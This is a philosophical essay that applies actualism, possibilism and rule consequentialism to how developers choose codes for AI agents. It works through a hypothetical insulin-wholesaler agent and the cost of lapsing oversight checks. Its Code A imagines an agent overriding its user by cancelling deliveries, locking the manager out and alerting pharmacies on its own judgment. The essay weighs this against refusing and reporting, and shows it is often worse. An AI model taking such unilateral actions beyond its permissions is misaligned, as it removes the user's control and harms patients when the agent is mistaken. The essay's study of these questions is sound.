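# Actualism and possibilism in choosing a moral code for AI agents

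## The choice between an ideal code and a realistic one

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in ethics about what people ought to do when they could do the best thing but would fail to see it through. Possibilists hold that they ought to start on the best course anyway, while actualists hold that they ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best, given their failings. Philosophers have debated these views since the 1970s, mostly using short stories about promises and invitations.

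A company that trains an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by operating software, sending messages or spending money) faces a similar choice. The developer tries to train a *code* into the agent, meaning a set of rules, priorities and dispositions. It could aim for the *ideal code*, which would have the best consequences if everyone it addresses fully adopted it. Or it could aim for the *realistic code*, which will have the best consequences given how the agent will actually follow it and what others will do. If training worked perfectly and everybody else behaved well, these would be the same code. They differ when the rules that would work best if followed perfectly do the most damage when followed badly. The philosophers on both sides wrote about people, so applying their views to developers and models is an inference, and at some points a contestable one.

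### Two codes for one agent

Suppose an agent handles orders and deliveries for a drug wholesaler. While booking a lorry, it finds a document showing that its user, the warehouse manager, is about to send out insulin that failed a safety test. Its response depends on the code its developer had trained into it. Under Code A, the agent intervenes on its own judgment and may cancel the delivery, lock the manager out of the system and warn the pharmacies. Under Code B, the agent refuses to book the lorry and reports what it found to a contact the developer chose in advance.

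The payoffs here are invented, with zero standing for an agent that has no rule for such cases. Code A is worth 100 when the model applies it as intended, because the harm stops at once. It is worth −150 when the model misapplies it. For example, the batch may have passed a retest that the agent never saw, and patients go without insulin for a week. Code B is worth 60 when the model applies it as intended, because a report takes time and some of the bad insulin gets through. It is worth 40 when the model misapplies it, because a person reads the report and can catch the mistake.

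Let p be the share of cases in which the model applies its code as intended. The average payoffs are then:

Code A: 100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

Code B: 60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p

The two are equal when 230p = 190, which puts p at about 0.83.

| Share of cases applied as intended (p) | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 58 |
| 0.83 (break-even) | about 57 | about 57 |
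| 0.7 | 25 | 54 |

Code A is the ideal code because it scores 40 points more than B when p is 1. It is the realistic code only for a model that gets more than about five in six cases right. At four in five, A scores 50 and B scores 56, and at three in five, A does no better than having no rule. The threshold is this high because a mistaken intervention scores so low. Choosing A over B gains 40 points when the model is right and loses 190 when it is wrong, so A is better only if p is above 190/(190 + 40), or about 0.83. If a mistaken intervention scored −50 instead, the threshold would be about 0.69.

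The calculation assumes that the model is equally reliable under both codes. This may be wrong, since refusing and reporting is simpler, but the difference would matter little here. Code B averages between 40 and 60 however reliable the model is, so Code A needs a p between 0.76 and 0.84 to match it.

*Installation cost* can matter more. This is everything that people give up to get a code accepted. For human beings, that means teaching and sanctions, and for a model it means training, testing and lost usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives a similar calculation for moral education. A demanding code that is worth 5 points more than a simple one once people have accepted it is still worse overall if teaching it uses up 7 points and teaching the simple one uses up 1. In the insulin case, if Code A's installation cost were 20 points per case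 higher than Code B's, the break-even point would rise to 0.91.

A developer who cares only about consequences, knows p, and cannot change it needs only this arithmetic to choose a code. The philosophical problem arises when p is low because someone won't do something they could do.

### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example of that trouble comes from Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman. In the version retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and does the work, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and ends up with a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then never reads the paper, the student gets no offer. Procrastinate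 is able to do the work, but if she agreed, she would not do it. Later writers often replace the paper with a book. Chung's *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019) discusses a version in which the professor is the best possible reviewer, but the book goes unreviewed if she accepts.

Should she agree? Possibilists answer that she should. *Possibilism* is the view that you ought to do an act if it belongs to the best course of action open to you, even if you would not complete that course. Agreeing belongs to the best course, which is to agree and then comment. Actualists answer that she should decline. *Actualism* is the view that you ought to do the act that would in fact turn out best, given what you would go on to do. Declining leads to a second-rate offer, and agreeing leads to none. (A later view, *securitism*, counts as your options only the courses of action that you can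 make sure of by what you decide now.)

In *What's wrong with possibilism*, Woodard stresses that actualists and possibilists agree that the agent could do the later act but would not. They disagree about which of these two facts settles what the agent ought to do now.

The possibilist answer rests on a plausible-looking principle of logic: if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. Procrastinate ought to agree and comment, so she ought to agree. The debate grew out of an argument about this principle. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda claimed that it made utilitarianism contradict itself. If a teacher would do the most good by opening the window and shutting the door, the principle implies that he ought to do each. But for a utilitarian, an obligatory act must do more good than any alternative, so opening the window must do more good than shutting the door, and vice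 versa. Lars Bergström replied that two acts you can do together are not alternatives. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal proposed judging an act by whether it belongs to the best set of acts available, a view later named possibilism. Harold Zellner then described a case in which an act belongs to the best plan but would lead to the worst result. A teacher's best plan is to travel to campus and teach, but if he went he would skip the class, which is the worst thing he could do.

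### From certain failure to a rate of failure

Procrastinate is certain to fail because the story stipulates it, whereas a developer has a rate at which agents fail. A case from Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* can easily be extended to cover such rates. Alice's former partner has invited her to his wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, declining and doing some research at home is worth 15, and going and getting drunk is worth −20. If Alice would certainly get drunk at the wedding, an actualist compares −20 with 15 and tells her to decline. Now suppose instead that she would stay sober with probability p. Accepting is then worth 40p − 20 on average, which is more than 15 only when p is above 0.875. The same calculation applies to the choice between the ideal code and the realistic one.

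Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* defends a switch of this kind on metaphysical grounds. It argues that if people are free, there is not yet a fact about what they would do later, only a probability between 0 and 1, and that obligations should depend on that probability. A developer can use probabilities without accepting this argument, because its p is a frequency that it can estimate by testing the model many times.

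The article's discussion of stakes is more useful to a developer. A doctor, Stella, can cure Bob with two injections. The first one alone would harm him, and with neither he stays ill. If she gave the first, she would not give the second. When the first injection alone would kill Bob, Cohen and Timmerman expect readers to side with the actualist and have her give neither. When Bob will die tomorrow anyway unless she cures him, they expect readers to side with the possibilist and have her give the first. These are their judgments, not survey results, but they match the arithmetic. The case for making the attempt gets weaker as the possible loss relative to the safe option grows, and stronger as the possible gain grows. With 40 points to gain and 190 to lose, the insulin case favours caution. If an agent were guarding against a catastrophe that a report would come too late to stop, the numbers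 would be different, and its developer might reach the opposite answer at the same p.

### Codes for a whole population

Moral philosophers have also compared codes directly, without going through single choices like Procrastinate's. *Rule consequentialism* is the view that acts are right or wrong according to the code whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. To decide whether a certain lie is wrong, a rule consequentialist asks which rule about lying would be best for people in general to accept, not whether this one lie would do some good.

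The *acceptance rate* of a code is the share of a population that has taken it to heart. *Compliance* is doing what the code requires in a given case, and someone who accepts a code may still break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rule consequentialists moved from counting the effects of compliance to counting those of acceptance, because a rule that people have absorbed can do good or harm apart from the acts it leads to, for instance by reassuring them. Something similar could hold for AI agents, though this is an extrapolation. A warehouse manager who knows that the software may lock him out could start hiding documents from it, even if it never locks anyone out. The p in the example measures compliance, so it leaves out this effect.

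Teaching never reaches everyone, so a code may face *partial compliance*, in which some of those it addresses do not follow it. A code written for perfect compliance would contain no rules about punishment, since teaching them would take effort and nobody would need them. Rule consequentialists have responded by judging codes on the assumption that less than 100 per cent of the population accepts them. Richard Brandt, one of the theory's main architects, also counted the burden of teaching a code against it. Another response is a *conditional code*, whose rules prescribe different conduct depending on how many others comply.

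### Whose failure it is

An AI agent's code can fall short of full adoption because the model doesn't follow it, the developer doesn't keep up the supervision it needs, or other people and systems act on different codes. Any of these can make the ideal code the wrong one to install, but they raise different philosophical questions, because the actualism–possibilism debate concerns only an agent's own later acts.

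Lapsed supervision fits the debate almost exactly. Suppose that weekly checks on the agent's decisions would hold p at 0.9, that without them p would slip to 0.7, and that the developer, whichever code it installed, would drop the checks within a year to save money. Leave aside what the checks cost. Code A with checks is worth 75, Code B without checks 54, and Code A without checks 25. The developer is now Professor Procrastinate. Possibilists would have it install Code A, because it could keep up the checks, and actualists would have it install Code B, because it would not. (This treats a company as a single agent with obligations of its own, which is itself open to argument.)

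Possibilists treat the model's lapses differently from the developer's own. Woodard points out that they look at what an agent could do, rather than what it would do, only for the agent whose obligations are in question. For other people and the rest of the world, they count what would happen, just as actualists do. So if the model will apply Code A correctly in 70 per cent of cases and the developer can do nothing to raise that figure, possibilists also choose Code B. The two views disagree only where the developer could raise the figure with further work but would not do it.

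One could instead ask whether the model itself ought to begin an intervention that it would botch halfway through. The later acts would then be its own, so the debate would apply directly, provided that an AI model can have obligations. Even then, the match would be imperfect, because most of the philosophers' cases depend on weakness of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ignorance or lack of skill can produce the same structure, and one of those seems the more likely explanation when an agent mistakes an old test report for a current one.

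Rule consequentialism is the closest counterpart to possibilism when the question is how third parties will act. Woodard imagines that Smith acts first and Jones second, that the best code requires a certain act of each, and that Jones would not do his part. A rule consequentialist will normally tell Smith to do his part anyway. But Woodard also notes that the leading versions of the theory make exceptions when the stakes are high enough, so Smith may break the pattern to avert a disaster. Someone who wants to install Code A even though pharmacies would ignore its warnings therefore needs an argument about what general rules are for, which possibilism alone does not provide.

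Anyone making such an argument also has to explain who is at fault when everyone responds sensibly to everyone else's failure. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) describes a patient who will die without surgery, and who will die in agony if Dr. Slice cuts and nobody stitches the wound. Slice and the other doctor, Patch, will each go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, since no one will stitch, and Patch has no incision to stitch, yet it seems that the two of them have wronged the patient. Estlund concludes that some moral requirements apply to a combination of acts and not to any single agent. Developers and pharmacies could end up in the same position. Warnings from AI agents do good only if pharmacies act on them, and pharmacies have reason to prepare for such warnings only if agents send reliable ones. If neither side does its part, the arrangement with the best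 consequences never comes about, and on Estlund's account it would not follow that the developer ought to have installed Code A.

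## The case for installing the code that would be best if fully adopted

Possibilists and rule consequentialists can both argue for installing the ideal code, but they address different failures. Possibilists hold that an agent's foreseeable lapses do not cancel its obligations, which is relevant to what the developer itself will later neglect. Rule consequentialists judge a code by the consequences of its general adoption, regardless of what others are doing now. Applying either argument to developers is an inference.

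### Duties that survive a forecast

Cohen and Timmerman define possibilism as the view that, at time t, a person ought to do an act at a later time t′ if and only if she can, at t, do it at t′, and doing it then is part of the best set of acts she can perform from t′ until the last time she can act. The set extends to the end of her life because a shorter one might leave out a later act that makes the first one worth doing. Her one basic obligation is to carry out the whole set, and her other obligations derive from it. For example, Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to read the paper only because agreeing is part of the best set of acts, which also includes reading it.

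Fred Feldman's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, uses the possible worlds, or ways things could go, that the agent can still bring about. She ought to see to it that something happens if it happens in one of those worlds and no such world without it is as good as that one. In Procrastinate's best world she agrees and reads the paper, and no world in which she declines is as good. So she ought to agree, regardless of which world she would in fact choose.

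Both versions support the principle that whoever ought to do A and B ought to do A. In symbols, with O for "ought to":

O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B)

If the best set of acts contains both A and B, it contains A, so an agent who ought to do both ought to do A. A simple form of actualism violates this principle. It implies that Procrastinate ought to agree and do the reading, because doing both would turn out better than declining. But it also implies that she ought to decline, because if she agreed she wouldn't do the reading, and that would turn out worse. She can't both agree and decline. Some actualists give up the principle, while others have revised their theory to keep it.

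Possibilists also complain that actualists let people off too easily by allowing bad character to reduce a person's duties. A conscientious professor who received the same request would owe the student a careful reading, but on the actualist view Procrastinate does not, because she is lazy.

The same complaint applies to the developer that would drop its weekly checks on the insulin agent to save money. Possibilists would have it install Code A (intervene) and keep checking, since it can. If the developer argues for Code B (refuse and report) because it will have stopped checking by next spring, it is using its own expected negligence to justify a worse code. Even someone who rejects possibilism might find that hard to accept from a company that will keep the savings while patients bear the risk. The payoffs in this example are averages over many cases, whereas most possibilists rank courses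 of action by how they would actually turn out. Michael Zimmerman has defended a version that uses expected value, which suits a developer better.

But a possibilist's advice can depend on who counts as the developer, even when the facts are the same. Suppose the head of training picks the code in March, and a finance director she can't influence will make cuts to the checks in November. If the developer is the company, the cuts are its own later act, and a possibilist would tell it to install Code A. If the developer is the head of training, the cuts are someone else's act, which she has to take into account, and a possibilist would tell her to install Code B.

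If Procrastinate asked a friend what to do, the friend should surely tell her to decline, and some critics conclude from this that she ought to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman replies that advisers, too, ought to do the best they can, which sometimes means giving false advice. If a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, the adults should not tell him to turn right. By the same reasoning, a regulator that expects a company to drop its checks should recommend Code B, even though the company ought to install Code A. This is awkward for anyone who writes public guidance, because the guidance would have to misstate the company's obligations to do any good.

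### When doing what you ought makes things worse

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on a possibilist obligation can lead to the worst result available, as it would if Procrastinate agreed. In a worse version of the case, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the student is left without an offer and commits suicide. Under possibilism, Procrastinate still ought to agree, however terrible the result, because his obligation doesn't depend on what he would actually do if he agreed.

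In the insulin example, suppose that the model's success rate, p, would fall to 0.5 without checks, not 0.7. Code A would then average −25, which is worse than having no rule, and Code B would average 50. The developer could keep up the checks, so it still ought to install Code A. This would be true even if p would fall to 0.2 without checks, which would give Code A an average of −100.

Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and read the paper, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't read it. The conditional obligation is to decline because that is the best of the options in which she doesn't read the paper. So possibilists can agree that she should decline if she is going to neglect the paper, while insisting that she ought not to neglect it.

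Holly Goldman and Christopher Woodard press the objection with cases of self-interest, where the possibilist verdict looks stranger. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and fly, but she is afraid of flying and would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this makes no difference to whether she should buy the ticket. Zimmerman answers that Smith has as much control over boarding as she would if a friend were waiting at the other end, so possibilists treat the two cases alike. Their view is then consistent, but it still recommends buying a ticket that Smith will waste. A company that paid for a year of monitoring software and never switched it on would waste its purchase in the same way.

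The reply from conditional obligations is incomplete as advice about which code to install. The developer ought to install Code A and keep checking, and it ought to install Code B given that it won't keep checking, but it can install only one of them. Possibilists deny that the second obligation, plus a forecast that the developer will drop the checks, implies an unconditional obligation to install B, because the developer can still keep checking.

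Some philosophers have filled the gap by ranking obligations. Michael McKinsey proposed that a person who will fall short of the best course has a separate obligation for each available course better than the one she will in fact take. If Ben has three buttons that kill one, two and three people respectively, and he presses the third for no good reason, he violates three obligations: to press none, to press the first and to press the second. The developer has four courses, worth 75 (A with checks), 58 (B with checks), 54 (B without) and 25 (A without). It violates three obligations if it installs A and drops the checks, but two if it installs B and drops them. Goldman, who recognises only a primary and a secondary obligation, holds that it is better to fulfil the secondary one than to violate both.

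A developer that is sure it will stop checking and wants to do the least harm should therefore install Code B, as an actualist would say. Possibilists add that the developer has still failed in its first duty. For accountability, it should tell its board and customers that they are getting the weaker code because of a budget decision, not because the model is incapable of anything better.

If the developer is unsure whether it will keep checking, neither obligation helps much, since neither depends on how likely the lapse is. Let q be the chance that the checks continue. Code A is then worth 25 + 50q and Code B is worth 54 + 4q, so A is better when q is above about 0.63. A 70 per cent chance of keeping up its checks therefore gives a developer a good case for the ideal code.

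### A code for everyone

Rule consequentialists start from the idea that morality is shared. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) contrasts their test for a way of making moral decisions with that of act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences. Act consequentialists recommend to each person whatever way of deciding would do the most good if that person internalized it, so people in different circumstances may get different recommendations. Rule consequentialists recommend to everyone the way of deciding that would do the most good if everyone internalized it. People then have common guidelines, which they can state in public and hold one another to.

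Brad Hooker's full formula, from *Ideal Code, Real World*, is that an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the code whose internalisation "by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" has the greatest expected value (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). By convention, the overwhelming majority is about 90 per cent. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and the calculation includes the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. If several codes tie for best, Hooker chooses the one closest to conventional morality.

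Hooker assumes an ideal level of acceptance for a code, but he doesn't assume that people apply it perfectly. He argues against having people work out the expected value of every option, because they would often lack the facts, put more effort into finding them than the decision justified, and bias the results in their own favour. Others would know this and stop trusting them. Code A resembles the procedure he rejects, since the agent acts on its own judgment of what would do the most good. Hooker imagines one way of deciding that produces 990 ideal acts and 10 disasters, and another that produces 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than ideal. The second may well do more good. If each disaster in the insulin case scored −10,000 instead of −150, 990 correct interventions and 10 disasters would total −1,000, while Code B would score almost 60,000 over the same thousand cases.

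So Code B could be the best code for general adoption on Hooker's test if models that had thoroughly absorbed Code A would still misread test reports. Rule consequentialists can defend a developer against the complaint that other companies have not installed the same code or that pharmacies will not act on the warnings, but they do not excuse a developer for ignoring its own model's mistakes.

Installing a code is itself an act, so a rule consequentialist will ask which rule for choosing codes would be best for developers in general to accept. It might be "install the code that would be best if everyone adopted it" or "install the code that will do best given how your model behaves". The second rule relies on each company to estimate its own model's failures honestly, though it sounds more sensible. Hooker's worry about bias applies here. A company that can save money with a simpler code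 has a motive to conclude that its model could not have followed a better one, and a company that wants to advertise a heroic agent has a motive to conclude the opposite. The first rule would leave less room for either bias. This is probably the best rule-consequentialist argument for the ideal code, though it would be weaker if outsiders measured the failures.

### Where models differ from people

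The best moral code for AI models could be longer and more demanding than the best code for people, if training instils difficult rules more easily than upbringing does. For Hooker, moral rules can be only so numerous, complex and strict. Long or complicated codes are hard to learn, and demanding ones are hard to live by because people care far more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers. An AI model can keep a long document in view while it works, and it has no children to favour over strangers. Researchers would still need to test whether models follow such a code.

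Developers can also spread the burden of installing a code over many cases. Each generation of children has to learn moral rules afresh, whereas one training run serves every copy of a model. Suppose the burden of installing Code A were 20,000 points greater than that of installing Code B. If the model handled only 1,000 cases, the extra burden would again be 20 points per case, with a threshold of 0.91. Over a million cases, it would be 0.02 points per case, and the threshold would drop back to about 0.83. A developer that retrains its model every few months would lose some of this advantage.

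Because one code governs every copy of a model, a developer can also take literally the usually hypothetical question "What if everyone did that?" Hooker reports that Derek Parfit came to base much of his case for rule consequentialism on acts that harm a great many people, each of them very slightly. No single act makes a noticeable difference, so the wrong has to lie in what people do together. One needless call by an agent to a public health line does no noticeable harm, but if ten million copies of the agent call on the same morning, nobody else gets through. The developer has to choose for all the copies at once, so general adoption is the natural test of its code, at least for its own model.

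However, copies of one model also share mistakes. Human carers usually misjudge different situations, but the copies will tend to make the same mistake in the same week. If the agent reads a certain kind of retest certificate as a failure, every wholesaler using the agent could cancel good insulin at the same time, leaving patients with no other supplier. The average payoff per case does not show this, because the harm of a cancelled delivery depends on how many others are cancelled. Applying a code correctly therefore matters more when more copies share it.

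Another argument for the ideal code is that a code lowered to fit present failings may entrench them. Suppose the model applies Code A correctly in 70 per cent of cases now, and engineers can raise that figure by five percentage points a year by studying its mistakes in use. Under Code B, they would have no mistaken interventions to study, so the figure would stay at 70 per cent. With the same number of cases each year, Code A averages 25 points per case in the first year and 37.5 in the second, and it passes Code B's steady 54 in the fourth. By the end of the sixth year, Code A is ahead overall, with yearly averages that add up to 337.5 against Code B's 324.

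This argument has force, but it isn't specific to the case for the ideal code. Someone who wants the code that will in fact do best should also count later improvements, and will prefer Code A if the forecast is sound and six years is a reasonable wait. The engineers may not need to deploy Code A to learn from its mistakes. They could run it in simulated warehouses and keep Code B in the real ones, which would spare the patients who would otherwise suffer during the first three years.

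### Rules for a world that isn't there

Rule consequentialists choose rules for a world in which nearly everyone accepts them, but apply those rules in a world where many people do not accept them. Critics argue that this gives the wrong answer in some cases. This ideal-world objection has several versions.

- **Boat.** Ten people have fallen from a ship, and ten people on deck could each easily throw one lifejacket. If everyone accepted the best rule, each would throw one and all ten swimmers would live. One passenger throws hers and sees that the other nine are doing nothing. The rule seems to ask no more of her, so nine people drown.
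- **Fishing.** The members of a fishing community use small nets. If they all switched to trawlers, the fish would run out, so the best rule forbids trawlers. But nobody has switched yet. One trawler would leave plenty of fish, and its owner could spend the extra income on the community.
- **Gremlin.** A gremlin will make everyone enormously happy if they all accept a rule requiring a jumping jack at noon. If some people don't accept the rule, any jumping jack at noon gives everybody a mild headache. Most people have not accepted it, yet the best code seems to tell those who follow it to jump.

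Parfit gives a political example that is less fanciful than gremlins. Pacifism has excellent results if everyone is a pacifist and bad results if others are aggressive.

AI agents could be in similar positions. Suppose ten agents from different developers each deliver to one of ten pharmacies, and the ideal code tells each agent to warn its own pharmacy about the bad insulin. If only one agent has this rule, it follows its code perfectly by warning one pharmacy while the other nine pharmacies go on dispensing the insulin. Similarly, a rule that agents must attach a coded safety label to every message would be valuable if all systems could read the label, but would only add clutter if hardly any could. An agent trained to believe whatever other agents tell it would do well among honest agents but could lose its user's money to the first dishonest one.

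The critics can accept that breaking the best rule is sometimes wrong even when it would do more good. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's case, a surgeon could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy orphan. If surgeons generally did this, everyone would be afraid of doctors, so the best code forbids it, and most people agree with the code. They also think that a parent who has promised to take her two children to the park should keep the promise, even if taking the neighbours' three children would create slightly more happiness. A good reply to the objection has to allow the passenger on the boat to break the best rule without also allowing the surgeon to take the organs.

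A developer that cares only about results may see no reason to keep to the ideal code in any of these cases. Hooker denies that rule consequentialists must start from a commitment to producing the best results. His argument for the theory is that it fits people's considered moral judgments better than its rivals do and bases those judgments on one impartial principle. If that is the reason to accept the theory, cases like Boat are especially damaging, because the theory appears to get them wrong.

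### An exception for disasters

Hooker himself replies by adding an exception to the code. People who internalised the best rules would also internalise a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the others. This rule handles Boat, since nine deaths are a disaster and throwing more lifejackets requires almost no sacrifice. It also handles pacifism when the aggressor is about to kill people. It doesn't help with Fishing or Gremlin, where the ideal code makes people lose some income or get a headache.

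Parfit's late work helps with those smaller cases. Douglas Portmore had objected that rule consequentialists ask people to bear burdens for the sake of the environment even when nobody else is doing so and the sacrifice achieves nothing. Hooker reports Parfit's answer that the best rules have to work at different rates of acceptance, and that one of them would tell people not to make sacrifices that do no good. That rule would let the villager use his trawler. It also makes the code depend on what others are doing, which moves it partway from the ideal code towards a conditional one.

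The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the disaster rule fits with the rest of Hooker's theory. Hooker holds that morality can demand sacrifices that add up to a significant loss over a whole life, but no more, because a stricter rule would be too hard to instil. The reviewer imagines Molly, who could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam. Hooker's limit seems to let her keep her money, even though hundreds of children going blind seems to be a clear case of disaster. Disasters like this happen every day, so either the disaster rule demands a great deal or "disaster" must be defined narrowly.

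Hooker's limit on sacrifice would not restrain an AI agent, which has no fortune to give away and no friendships to neglect. Other people would bear the burden of its interventions. Without some other limit, a rule to prevent disasters could lead the agent to override its user's instructions whenever it expected serious harm, which is close to Code A.

The model would also have to recognise disasters correctly. Suppose a developer adds a disaster exception to Code B, and 10 in every 1,000 cases are real disasters. The model identifies all 10, but also misclassifies 2 per cent of the other 990 cases as disasters, producing about 20 false alarms. In the insulin example, a mistaken intervention scores 190 points less than a mistaken report, so the false alarms lower the total score by about 3,800 points. The exception is worth having only if stopping a real disaster scores more than about 380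 points above reporting it. That is plausible when a report would come too late to save hundreds of lives, but not in most situations a warehouse agent will face. A developer could write the exception narrowly, but in each case it leaves out, an agent following the code might fail to protect people from harm.

### Mixing the two kinds of consequentialism

Hybrid consequentialism is a recent attempt to give the right answer in all five cases. On this theory, as in act consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best consequences, but some of the value in an outcome is value *for the person acting*. An outcome is better for her if she acted on a principle from the ideal code and thereby showed a virtue. A disposition counts as a virtue only if it does good where other people share it and is also desirable, for her and for those around her, in the world as it is.

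| Case | Ideal code alone | With the disaster rule | Hybrid consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Throw one lifejacket | Throw more | Throw more |
| Fishing | Use the small net | Use the small net | Use the trawler |
| Gremlin | Jump at noon | Jump at noon | Don't jump |
| Surgeon | Don't operate | Unclear | Don't operate |
| Promise | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it |

How the disaster rule applies to the surgeon is unclear, because Hooker gives a single death as an example of a disaster and the surgeon could prevent five. Hooker could answer that people would avoid hospitals if they knew doctors followed such a rule, so the best version of it would not extend to killing patients. Hybrid consequentialists reach their verdict by holding that refusing to kill shows a virtue with enough value for the surgeon to outweigh the lives he could save. On the boat, doing one's fair share may also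 be a virtue, but it has too little value to outweigh nine lives. The disposition to jump at noon fails the second test because it only gives people headaches.

The theory fits the cases partly because its defenders can adjust the weights. It becomes ordinary act consequentialism if acting virtuously has very little value, and rule consequentialism if acting virtuously has a great deal. Defenders have to use moral judgments about cases to set the weight, so those judgments can't also be strong evidence for the theory. Hooker's version also leaves some weights open, including how much priority to give the worst off.

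A developer that accepted the hybrid theory would give up the claim that the ideal code settles what its agent should do. The code would still matter where following it showed a virtue, if an AI model can have virtues. But a disposition to cancel deliveries and lock out managers is desirable in the world as it is only if the model is usually right about when to do it, so the second test again depends on p. A disposition to refuse and report would pass this test more easily, because people can tolerate an agent that sometimes refuses or reports by mistake.

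## The case for installing the best code given how it will be followed

A developer that expects its model to misapply a demanding code has a reason to install a simpler one. Actualists think people should allow for their own expected failings in the same way. Goldman's *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976) begins with a character in Iris Murdoch's novel *The Bell* who holds that "one must perform the lower act which one can manage and sustain" rather than a higher act that one would bungle. Goldman argues that the character is right. Jordan Howard Sobel independently developed a similar view in the same year, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave it a more general form ten years later.

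### What would happen next

In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) define the value of an option as "the value of what would in fact be the case" if the agent took it. What would be the case includes whatever else she would do at the same time or afterwards.

In one of Goldman's examples, a woman is choosing a birthday present for her sister, who would enjoy a record more than a book. The best plan is to buy the record and send it. But if the woman bought the record, she would like it so much that she would keep it, and she would have no money left for another present. If she bought the book, she would send it. Goldman concludes that she ought to buy the book.

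Goldman supports this verdict by comparing a person's future self with other people. A lecturer who knows students read whatever is lying about her office will lock up confidential records. If she also knows she cannot resist reading letters of recommendation about herself, she should keep away from those letters too. She can decide today not to look, but she may change her mind tomorrow. Goldman therefore thinks the lecturer's control over her own later acts is no more direct than her control over the students' acts.

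A possibilist can answer that the lecturer will have direct control over her own hands tomorrow, but will never have it over the students' hands. The two sides disagree in large part about whether this difference matters today. The difference is smaller in a company, because the people who will decide next year whether to keep checking an agent's decisions may not work there yet.

### One step at a time

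Goldman's theory is more complicated than "do what would turn out best", because that rule leads to contradictions when it covers future acts. In Goldman's example, Jones can go to her office or stay at home. At the office she could attend a faculty meeting and cast the deciding vote for a good proposal, which would be the best outcome. But nobody has told her that the proposal is on the agenda, so she would talk to a student instead. She would wrongly think he was faking his psychological problems and discourage him from seeking help, and he would later have a breakdown. At home she would do research and write up her lecture notes.

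Suppose the rule is that Jones ought to do a later act whenever it would lead to something better than the other acts open to her at that point. Once at the office, she would do better to attend the meeting than to talk to the student, and once at home, she would do better to do research than to wash the laundry. Under this rule, she ought to attend the meeting and she ought to do research, but she cannot do both.

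To avoid this, Goldman starts with the acts that Jones can do immediately. Staying at home would lead to a better outcome than going to the office, so Jones ought to stay at home. Goldman then compares the acts that would be open to Jones at home, and so on down that branch. The result is a single consistent plan to stay at home, do research and write up the notes. If Jones goes to the office anyway, her obligations change when she arrives, and she then ought to attend the meeting.

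Sobel gets a consistent result by ranking whole lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts only lives that an agent could secure by something she can do now. Nothing Jones can do this morning would secure a life in which she votes.

Goldman's procedure can be applied to the developer that would drop its weekly checks on the insulin agent, although extending it to a company is an inference. The company would stop checking under either code, so the first step compares Code A without checks, worth 25 points per case, with Code B without checks, worth 54. The company therefore ought to install Code B. The second step compares Code B with checks, worth 58, and Code B without them, worth 54, so the company also ought to keep checking if the burden of doing so is less than 4 points per case. In that case, it cannot use Goldman's theory to justify both installing the simpler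 code and dropping the checks. If it installed Code A anyway, it ought to keep checking as long as the burden is no more than 50 points per case.

Critics find it odd to treat Jones's research as a settled fact when asking whether she should stay at home, but as one option among several when asking what she should do there. Goldman replies that people do this all the time when two agents are involved. If Green and White are driving towards each other and White will swerve to the right, Green should treat the swerve as settled when deciding what to do. But when we ask what White ought to do, swerving is only one of White's options.

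Goldman also accepts the possibilist's answer as a description of what a person would be obliged to do if she were an ideal moral agent, one who would do no wrong in any circumstances. In the insulin case, the company would owe its customers Code A with checks if it were a company that kept checking.

### Obligations that cannot all be fulfilled

Jackson and Pargetter hold that what someone ought to do depends on which options are being compared, whether single acts or whole courses of action. They therefore accept that Procrastinate has two conflicting obligations, one to decline and the other to agree and write the review, even though they also insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought to do.

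They reconcile the two claims by pointing out that Procrastinate ought to decline only because she would not write the review. If she agreed and wrote it, she would have no obligation to decline. So she can act in a way that would leave no obligation unfulfilled.

*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that this reply fails when the lapse is only very likely. A developer would face the same problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the company would keep checking, whichever code it installed. Code A is then worth 30 and Code B about 54, so the company ought to install Code B. Suppose it instead installs Code A and does keep checking. The chance of that was still only 10 per cent when it chose, so it has violated its obligation to install Code B, even though things turned out well. The post solves this by dropping the obligation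 to complete the whole course. On this view, it would be desirable for Procrastinate to agree and write the review, but she ought to decline. Goldman's version fits this solution better, and she expected it to be fairly easy to restate her principles in terms of probabilities.

Relating obligations to sets of options also leads to what philosophers call the lumping problem. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and that he would kill someone if he did not gamble. Gambling is better than what he would otherwise do, so it seems that he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that he ought to go to work when the comparison includes all three options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), from the same blog, treats the rest of the disagreement as verbal, since everyone agrees that gambling is better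 than killing and that work is better than either.

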